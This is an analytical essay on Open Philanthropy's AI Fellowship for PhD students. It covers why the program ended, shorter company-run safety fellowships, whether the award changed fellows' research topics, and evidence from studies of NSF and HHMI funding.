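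In its 2025 call for safety research, Open Philanthropy again listed the topics it wanted, including tests of whether misaligned AI systems could work together to get around the people monitoring them. It also wanted more experiments like *Sleeper Agents*, the study of planted behaviour that Evan Hubinger led and Mu co-wrote.

Still, Open Philanthropy ran the fellowship and its first alignment call at the same time, and made awards under both in April 2022, so it didn't treat them as alternatives then. Cotra was also far from certain in 2023 about which research to support. She wanted to know, for instance, how to tell whether an interpretability technique is promising, and whether research on "assistance games", in which an AI helps a person while remaining unsure what the person wants, could be useful for language models. A fellowship that lets students choose their own topics is one of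 the few programs a funder can run without answers to such questions. But Cotra wanted the answers partly so she could suggest projects to potential grantees, which is a different approach from the fellowship's.

Open Philanthropy was also creating more general schemes for individuals. In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, published in May 2022, Karnofsky and Berger told graduate students interested in improving the long-term future that they could apply for early-career funding or the Century Fellowship. They didn't mention the AI fellowship, though their list was incomplete and no round was open at the time. Bergal later posted on the Effective Altruism Forum about career development grants and funding for capacity building. Open Philanthropy may have thought the general schemes were enough, since one scheme for many kinds of people is easier to run than a separate one for machine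 learning PhD students.

The AI fellowship probably reached different people from grants for improving the long-term future, however. Someone who applies for such a grant has usually thought about the subject already. Open Philanthropy had advertised the fellowship to machine learning students in general, for example through the Women in Machine Learning group, and some of those students would have had no reason to look at a grant for people worried about catastrophe.

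### A PhD takes a long time

As AI improved, a five-year fellowship may have started to seem too slow. A student who began in autumn 2023 would typically finish in 2028. Cotra wrote in 2023 that advances in AI were rapidly changing which research projects were feasible, and that many projects she had funded would have been impossible a couple of years earlier. A thesis plan could become outdated just as quickly.

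The length of a PhD is the most speculative explanation for the program's end, because nobody at Open Philanthropy seems to have publicly connected the two. Dewey had already argued that students could contribute to alignment during the degree, and fellows could change topic whenever they liked. Open Philanthropy could also have limited the awards to students in their last two years. The Future of Life Institute had similar worries about AI, yet it kept taking applications for PhD funding until November 2025.

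### More students had already chosen safety

Open Philanthropy may also have decided that it no longer needed to attract students to AI safety, because many were coming anyway. Most of the 2022 class already wanted to work on alignment, and Cotra observed a year later that many technical people had recently become much more interested in safety.

Greater interest in the subject could make the award less valuable. In the earlier illustration, the gain from funding the star student was 3 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.60. If the subject became so popular that the star had a 25% chance of choosing it without the award, and still a 30% chance with it, the gain would fall to 3 × (0.30 − 0.25) = 0.15. But an award might also work better once there are more advisors and colleagues to join. If it raised the chance to 45%, the gain would again be 3 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.60.

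Open Philanthropy could also choose more committed students, and it had just done so with the 2022 class. Olsson's remark that the fellows were mostly not early-career safety researchers no longer clearly applied to that class. An increase in committed students is therefore a better reason to change how fellows were selected than to close the program.

There were faster ways to help new researchers than the fellowship. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy granted about $2 million for Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors for a few months. The grant was slightly larger than Open Philanthropy's share of the funding for the last fellowship class.

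### How Open Philanthropy closed other programs

Open Philanthropy explained in detail why it had given up or reduced some of its larger programs. Karnofsky and Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy was ending most of its work on US macroeconomic policy after the economy's rapid recovery from recession, and that it had made some final grants to organizations it would no longer support. It turned its criminal justice program into an independent organization, Just Impact, with $50 million to start. Karnofsky and Berger also admitted that they had never had a clear theory of how to build political support for much higher immigration.

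It gave less explanation for ending the *Technology Policy Fellowship*, which was more like the PhD fellowship. The policy fellowship placed people in US government offices and think tanks, and all 15 finalists in its first year found a place. Open Philanthropy now states at the top of the page that the program is no longer running and suggests career development funding instead, but gives no reason.

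Open Philanthropy did explain why it stopped funding university groups. It passed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, a field-building organization, because it generally preferred to hand off its small grant programs when another organization could run them. The PhD fellowship was also small, but there is no sign that Open Philanthropy arranged for the Future of Life Institute or anyone else to take it over.

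The lack of an explanation is only weak evidence that anything had gone wrong. Open Philanthropy had budgeted for the existing fellows over five years, so it could stop choosing new ones without ending anyone's funding. Most likely, nobody was free to run a round in October 2022, and once Cotra could hire people, she preferred to start new programs. The institute's award and the early-career grants would have made it easier to end the fellowship.

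### What students could apply for afterwards

After 2022, the closest substitute for a student who wanted to work on safety was the Future of Life Institute's PhD award. Its last application deadline was 21 November 2025. The institute is taking no fellowship applications in the fall of 2026 while it reconsiders the program's direction, and it has no timeline for a decision. The pause also affects its postdoctoral awards and its fellowships for PhD students who study AI governance in the United States and China. Students applying to PhD programs this fall therefore can't get long-term support through the fellowships run in 2022 by the two funders that shared that year's class.

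Open Philanthropy's more general schemes only partly replaced the fellowship. Coefficient Giving's page for the Century Fellowship, which gives a deadline of 14 September 2023, lists legal and tax advice, help with setting up an organization and access to shared offices as benefits. These suited someone starting a project better than someone finishing a thesis. *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invited individuals and organizations to apply at any time, but it was not mainly meant to pay for research.

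AI companies now offer much shorter fellowships. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in its program since early 2025 and that over 65% of them have published work from it. Open Philanthropy chose about a fifth as many fellows in five years. Anthropic's fellows work with its mentors on safety questions it considers important. OpenAI's first round began on 14 September 2026 and runs until 5 February 2027, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. Its priorities include safety evaluation, robustness and the oversight of AI agents. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce a substantial piece of work, such as a paper or dataset, and gives fellows no access to its internal systems.

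| Program | Length | Support | Research topic | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Phil AI Fellowship | Up to 5 years | $40,000 a year, tuition and fees, $10,000 a year for research | Anything in AI | No class since 2022 |
| Future of Life Institute PhD fellowship | 5 years, with a possible extension | Stipend, tuition and fees, research fund | Existential safety | Paused |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week, about $15,000 a month for computing | Safety questions Anthropic prioritizes | Several cohorts since early 2025 |
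| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | Monthly stipend, computing, mentorship | Safety and alignment, with listed priorities | Under way |

The amounts for Anthropic come from Almeida (2026), *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute*, and apply to the cohorts that began in May and July 2026. The stipend for four months comes to about $67,000, which is what an Open Philanthropy fellow received over 20 months. The computing budget, at about $60,000, is larger than the old program's research allowance for a five-year PhD. For an experiment on large language models, that computing budget could matter more than several years of freedom.

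The companies can also be much surer of getting safety research, because they choose the people who do it and supervise their work. But fellows have less say over the topic and depend on a company that builds the systems they study. They also have only a few months to finish a project, which favours ideas that are likely to work. A doctoral student could take one of these fellowships during a PhD, but would still need someone else to fund the other four and a half years.

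## Whether the fellowship changed what its fellows worked on

Nine of the fellows' 41 main papers count as alignment work, and all nine are by fellows who were already interested in alignment, or something close to it, when Open Philanthropy chose them. So the main papers include no clear case of the program drawing a student to the subject. This doesn't rule out an effect, because nobody knows what the fellows would have studied without the award.

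| Class | Alignment | Reliability and society | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 2019 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 2020 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| 2021 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2022 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Total | 9 | 17 | 15 | 41 |

The share of alignment papers rose from one of 15 in the first two classes to three of 15 in the next two and five of 11 in the last. The share of general machine learning papers fell from nearly half to just over a quarter.

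Sorting the same papers by what the fellows' biographies mentioned at the time of the award is more revealing. The first row below uses the generous reading of the biographies, which counts six fellows from the first four classes and eight from 2022.

| Interest when chosen | Fellows | Alignment | Reliability and society | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment or something close to it | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
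| Other subjects | 27 | 0 | 12 | 15 |

If the fellowship had drawn many uncommitted students into alignment, some of the 27 fellows in the second row should have a main paper on alignment. But the split is suspiciously clean. The same author read the biographies, picked the papers and sorted them, and may have favoured papers that matched the biographies.

Looking at one paper per fellow also misses later changes in their research. At least three of the 27 went on to do work closer to alignment: Stanislav Fort on training assistants with human feedback, Jesse Mu on hidden behaviour in language models, and Maksym Andriushchenko on the safety of AI agents.

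The totals look better by the standards of Open Philanthropy, which considered work on reliability, interpretability and learning what people want promising for alignment. About 11 of the 17 reliability and society papers deal with these subjects. Together with the nine, they account for roughly half of the fellows. But most of the 11 authors were already working on these subjects too.

### Why the totals don't measure the effect

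Open Philanthropy chose fellows partly for their interest in making AI's long-term effects a central focus of their research, so fellows would show that interest afterwards even if the funding had no effect. The 2022 class, which has the most alignment papers, also had by far the most students who wanted to write them.

Selection can also hide a real effect. Suppose a student wants to study alignment, but her advisor only has a grant for medical imaging. The fellowship lets her study alignment, and she is counted in the first row of the table, along with students who would have done the same research with other funding. The table therefore can't show whether the program helped committed students stay with the subject, which could have been its main achievement.

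Many fellows had other funding, such as a Rhodes scholarship or support from the National Science Foundation. Most of the others were at universities that rarely leave a good computer science PhD student without a stipend. The award probably had more effect on the terms of these students' PhDs than on whether they did one.

The field was also changing. Later fellows wrote more about language models, but GPT-3 and its successors had the same effect on researchers everywhere, so this shift is not good evidence that the fellowship influenced them. The same systems made safety a more practical subject and created jobs in it. Fort and Mu both did the work mentioned above with Anthropic, which was recruiting machine learning researchers whether or not Open Philanthropy had funded them.

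The fellows' own statements don't establish whether the fellowship changed what they worked on. Several acknowledged the award in papers, but those acknowledgments don't show what they would otherwise have studied. Fong spoke to Oxford about reducing AI's risks at the time of her award, so she was describing a hope. A fellow looking back several years later could say more, for instance whether a conversation at a gathering had led to a project. Even then, people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise, and former fellows have reason to speak kindly of a funder they may apply to again.

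### The comparison that would answer the question

Open Philanthropy received more than 1,130 applications for its first four classes, so it had the material for a much better test. It could compare the fellows with near-misses, the applicants its staff had ranked just below the cut-off:

1. Collect the papers that both groups wrote before they applied and in the five or six years afterwards.
2. Remove names, universities and acknowledgments.
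3. Have several people who don't know who won an award sort the papers by topic, and check how often they agree.
4. Compare how much each group changed.

If *F* is the share of alignment work among the fellows' papers and *N* the share among the near-misses', then

effect = (*F*after − *F*before) − (*N*after − *N*before)

Suppose the fellows' share rose from 10% to 35%, while the share for applicants who narrowly missed the award rose from 10% to 25% over the same years. The award would then account for 10 points of the fellows' 25-point increase, and the growth of the field for the other 15.

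The small number of fellows seriously limits this comparison. If an award raised a student's chance of working on safety from 10% to 30%, as assumed earlier, a standard statistical test comparing the 41 fellows with one near-miss each would detect the difference only about 60% of the time. Using three near-misses per fellow would raise this to a little over 80%, though applicants further down the ranking are less similar to the fellows. If the award raised the chance only to 15%, even the larger comparison would usually miss the effect.

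The test would also miss any effect the program had on applicants it rejected. Hundreds of students had to consider whether AI's long-term effects interested them, and some may have kept thinking about it. Near-misses could also win similar awards elsewhere. In 2022, the Future of Life Institute funded three PhD students who did not receive the Open Philanthropy fellowship. If they had applied to both programs, they would count as near-misses despite receiving much the same support as the fellows.

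Studies of the National Science Foundation's graduate fellows, some of them covering awards made as early as 1952, compared the fellows with well-rated applicants who weren't funded, according to a review by NSF. Nobody appears to have published such a study of the Open Phil AI Fellowship, or a survey of its fellows. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, traced more than 600 people from nine other programs in AI safety and governance and found that over 10% of them went on to another fellowship. But records of where people went don't show what they would have done without the programs.

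### What outside money did for other graduate students

The best available substitute is research on the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship. That program is much larger, with about 2,000 awards a year since 2010, but it also chooses students on merit, gives them several years of funding and lets them take the money to another university.

In *Evaluation of the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship Program*, Bartolone, Halverson and colleagues (2014) surveyed 7,014 fellows and 3,199 people with honorable mentions from the award years 1994 to 2011. The foundation's reviewers place strong applicants in two groups. Some of the second group receive fellowships, and the rest receive honorable mentions. To estimate the fellowship's effect, the researchers compared only people from the second group, and weighted their answers so that fellows and people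 with honorable mentions had similar backgrounds.

| Outcome | Effect, in standard deviations | Distinguishable from zero |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity to choose one's own research projects | +0.102 | Yes |
| Ease of changing advisors | +0.021 | No |
| Ease of changing departments | −0.054 | No |
| Changing field of study | −0.057 | No |
| Training received in research, teaching, industry and policy | −0.100 | Yes |

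The money gave students slightly more choice. An effect of 0.1 means that the average fellow reported more freedom than 54% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no difference. In a supplementary analysis that accounted for university and other factors, fellows could also change advisors a little more easily. But fellows also received somewhat less training, partly because fewer of them worked as research assistants.

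The discouraging result on changing fields is weak evidence about Open Philanthropy's fellowship. The survey would probably have missed a student who moved from image recognition to alignment, because both are in computer science, unlike a move from chemistry to biology. The finding about freedom is more relevant, since Open Philanthropy's bet depended on it. It suggests that a no-strings award gives students only a little more freedom, perhaps because good students already have a fair amount of choice.

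Bartolone and colleagues also found that about half of the 2009 to 2011 fellows in computing and several other technical subjects thought another fellowship in their field was more desirable. Students like these are hard to influence with another stipend.

A later study, *Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021), used publication records instead of asking people. It covered 3,678 winners and honorable mentions from 1995 to 2005, with about half in each group. It matched the groups on characteristics such as field, type of university and earlier publications. It tracked each student from five years before the decision to ten years after it.

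Winning raised the chance of finishing the PhD by 2.5 percentage points and the chance of getting an academic research job by 4.3 points. It also raised the number of papers, adjusted for co-authorship, by about a tenth of the average. Among the most productive tenth of students, it had no detectable effect on the number of papers. That last comparison is shaky because it sorts students partly by what they published after the award, but it is relevant here because Open Philanthropy was looking for people who would have published a lot anyway.

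These figures are relevant to the worry that the fellowship sped up AI. In the earlier example, an award that changed some students' topics would add to other AI research only if it also made the students about 29% more productive. The effect on the productivity of the foundation's fellows was well below that, though a fellow who never changed topic could still have added a little to other AI research.

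In the study, winning an outside stipend also didn't seem to draw students away from their advisors. Winners were about four percentage points more likely than non-winners to publish with their advisor, and joint papers made up about the same share of both groups' work. A student's award can also change what the advisor works on. One professor told Graddy-Reed and colleagues that a student's award had been a chance to "branch out my research in a new direction".

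Another winner found the experience isolating, because the department didn't support the project and the winners had no contact with each other. Open Philanthropy planned gatherings to provide that contact, but neither study of the foundation's fellowship can show what difference the gatherings made.

### Freedom and direction

There is better evidence that freedom affects what established scientists work on. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the funder that Karnofsky admired. It gives biologists long, flexible support, whereas a typical grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lasts three to five years and has more specific aims.

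According to MIT News, the three economists identified 73 scientists who won the institute's support between 1993 and 1995 and followed their work through 2006. They compared them with 393 scientists with NIH grants who had won prizes early in their careers, and 92 who held a special NIH award for very promising projects. The institute's scientists produced more papers that were among the most cited in their fields. Their papers also used more new keywords, which the economists took as a sign that they were exploring new subjects.

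This partly supports Open Philanthropy's decision not to assign topics. The scientists already ran laboratories and had years of results, so they could tell a promising new subject from a fashionable one better than a second-year student can. More importantly, the measure counts any new keyword, so a fellow who moved from computer vision to robotics would score well without having come any closer to AI safety. Freedom seems to lead researchers to change subjects, but the study gives no evidence that they move towards the subjects the funder cares about.

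In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), the economist Kyle Myers studied what happens when a funder does name the subject. The NIH sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for projects on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning funding differed because of unrelated limits on the agency's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the agency wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

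He also estimated how much money it would take to get scientists to change direction. For each competition, he looked at how similar a scientist's earlier work was to the topic, how much money was available and whether the scientist applied. A scientist who passes up a large sum for a slightly unfamiliar topic must find changing direction costly. By his estimate, a scientist would want about $4 million to change their research by 30%, which is more than any of the agency's common grants provides. An earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), measured the change differently and put the price at an extra $1 million a year for a shift he called small.

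The average Open Philanthropy fellow cost about $212,000, roughly a twentieth of $4 million. The comparison exaggerates the problem, since a senior biologist's equipment, staff and reputation all depend on the old subject. A PhD student in machine learning mainly needs a computer and a willing advisor, and may not have settled on a subject yet. If changing direction gets more expensive over a career, students are the right people to pay, especially incoming ones, who were a small minority of the fellows.

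The fellowship also required less than the NIH did. Its fellows could keep the money without changing their research, so the amount of money needed to induce a change is only one factor in whether they changed. Myers remarked that he knew of no grant whose purpose was simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. Open Philanthropy's award could serve that purpose for a student who wanted it to. But Myers also found that effects fade, so judging the program by papers from the award years may mislead, since a fellow might write about safety while the money lasts and then return to an easier subject.

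Paying researchers to change topics may still be worthwhile. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020), the published version of the study, reports that targeted competitions seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. This weakens the case against Open Philanthropy restricting awards to safety research, because good researchers won't necessarily stay away when a funder names the topic.

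### How Open Philanthropy judged an earlier grant

Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Life Institute $1,186,000 towards the 2015 call for research proposals that Karnofsky later cited as a sign of academic interest. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), published a year before it chose the first fellows, Open Philanthropy tried to identify which results would have happened without that money.

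The institute funded 37 projects. About eight had been below the funding cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, so the other 29 would presumably have gone ahead anyway. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. If the contribution's only effect was to fund those eight, each cost Open Philanthropy about $148,000. This was uncertain, because the institute might have funded some of them without the contribution by making every grant smaller.

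Open Philanthropy's advice may have mattered as much as its money. Dario Amodei, then a scientific advisor to Open Philanthropy, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round. Ten did, and four won grants. Open Philanthropy thought those four would probably have failed in the first round without him. Howie Lempel, its main contact for the grant, concluded that taking part had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time.

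The institute credited its program with 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organized or attended. Open Philanthropy wrote in its review that its own contribution to such benefits was probably small, since the program would have gone ahead without its support. The same standard applies to the fellows' publications, which are evidence of the fellowship's effect only if the fellows would not have written them without it.

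The evaluation wasn't independent. A large part of it is Dewey's opinions of the projects, and he had helped run the call for proposals. The institute's staff also read the page before publication. Open Philanthropy admitted that most of the judgments rest on brief impressions.

Open Philanthropy had become more concerned about proposals that nominally addressed AI safety but in practice continued research that would have happened anyway. The fellowship gave students less reason to relabel their projects, since they didn't have to propose safety research, but it left them just as free to continue what they were already doing.

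The 2017 method would be hard to apply to the fellowship. A project below the funding line probably doesn't happen, so a funder can claim some credit for the projects it funds, but a rejected student usually does the PhD anyway. Open Philanthropy would have had to find out how the award changed fellows' theses, which a ranking of applicants can't show.

Open Philanthropy did plan to evaluate its grants more systematically. In his review of 2018, Karnofsky reported that it had intended to write an internal review of the impact and lessons of each major area that year, but only the criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare teams had done so. A staff member, Morgan Davis, was starting a group to check such reviews independently, and Karnofsky hoped that by 2020 the organization would have a much better idea of the impact of at least one or two areas.

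In early 2019, AI risk was an unlikely place for Open Philanthropy to begin evaluating its work. Karnofsky saw the first hints of impact in the two areas where results come soonest, and the fellowship had only one class, less than a year into the award. By 2022 there was enough material for at least an interim evaluation of the fellowship. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published one, though it may have done one privately.

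### Criticism of the results

The fellowship's early results look expensive under the narrow definition of alignment. The first four classes cost about $6.9 million by Open Philanthropy's figures, and four of their 30 fellows have a main paper on alignment, which works out to about $1.7 million per such fellow. All four were interested in alignment before the fellowship.

The figure is unfair in some ways. The money also paid for the other 26 fellows, whose work includes research on robustness and interpretability that safety researchers use, and each of the four wrote much more than one paper. Some of the return may come decades later, when fellows are professors with students of their own. But Hendrycks and Burns would probably have worked on safety without the fellowship, so their work can't be counted purely as a gain from it.

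Some critics thought there were better candidates. In the exchange where Catherine Olsson said that most fellows weren't early-career safety researchers, an anonymous poster claimed that PhD students already committed to AI safety were, on average, not much weaker than the groups funders had singled out. Olsson answered that this claim needed much more evidence. The poster then argued that safety students at universities ranked roughly tenth to thirtieth were comparable to several of those groups. Neither offered data. If the poster was right, there is a stronger case for funding committed students who would otherwise give up.

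A later, broader complaint was that Open Philanthropy had provided surprisingly little support for technical safety research of any kind. Peter Favaloro, who makes such grants there, replied that a shortage of grantmakers had held the work back. He added that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding. He was speaking of more recent years, but if the same was true in 2018, there may not have been a much better use for the fellowship's money, though there probably was for the staff time.

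### Criticism of the funder's influence

Some critics would also object if the fellowship did change what researchers work on. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that people interested in effective altruism, the far future and existential risk have formed a single community around AI safety, with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They examine the community's web forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions. In their account, members carry these ideas into companies, universities and policy organizations, and large donations have helped the ideas spread. They single out one donor in their introduction, the FTX Future Fund.

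Parts of this describe Open Philanthropy well. It deliberately funded professors, students and workshops at about the same time, and a young researcher in a field with so few funders may hesitate to call the funder's main concern misguided. A funder can also easily mistake its own influence for independent agreement when it chooses students from places it already funds, and Open Philanthropy chose some students from the Berkeley center in 2022.

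The fellowship is a weak example of a funder enforcing its views. Open Philanthropy chose most of the first 30 fellows from ordinary machine learning, and they didn't have to adopt its views to keep their funding. Pratyusha Kalluri criticized the values of the field during her fellowship, in terms closer to those of people who emphasize AI's present harms. Aidan Gomez told a newspaper that talk of catastrophe could distract politicians.

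Others worry more about the influence of companies. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the editors of the journal issue containing the paper by Ahmed and her colleagues argue that the "power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. Several fellows wrote their main papers with researchers at DeepMind, Google or Facebook, and those companies could offer a student computing power and a job as well as money. A stipend from elsewhere makes it slightly easier for a student to turn down such offers.

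Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related complaint, that researchers worried about existential risk formed their own intellectual community and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems. The fellowship worked against this separation by keeping its students in university departments, where advisors often had other interests and conference reviewers had no obligations to the funder. This exposed the safety-minded fellows to criticism from outside their community, but left the others with the usual incentives to continue their existing work.
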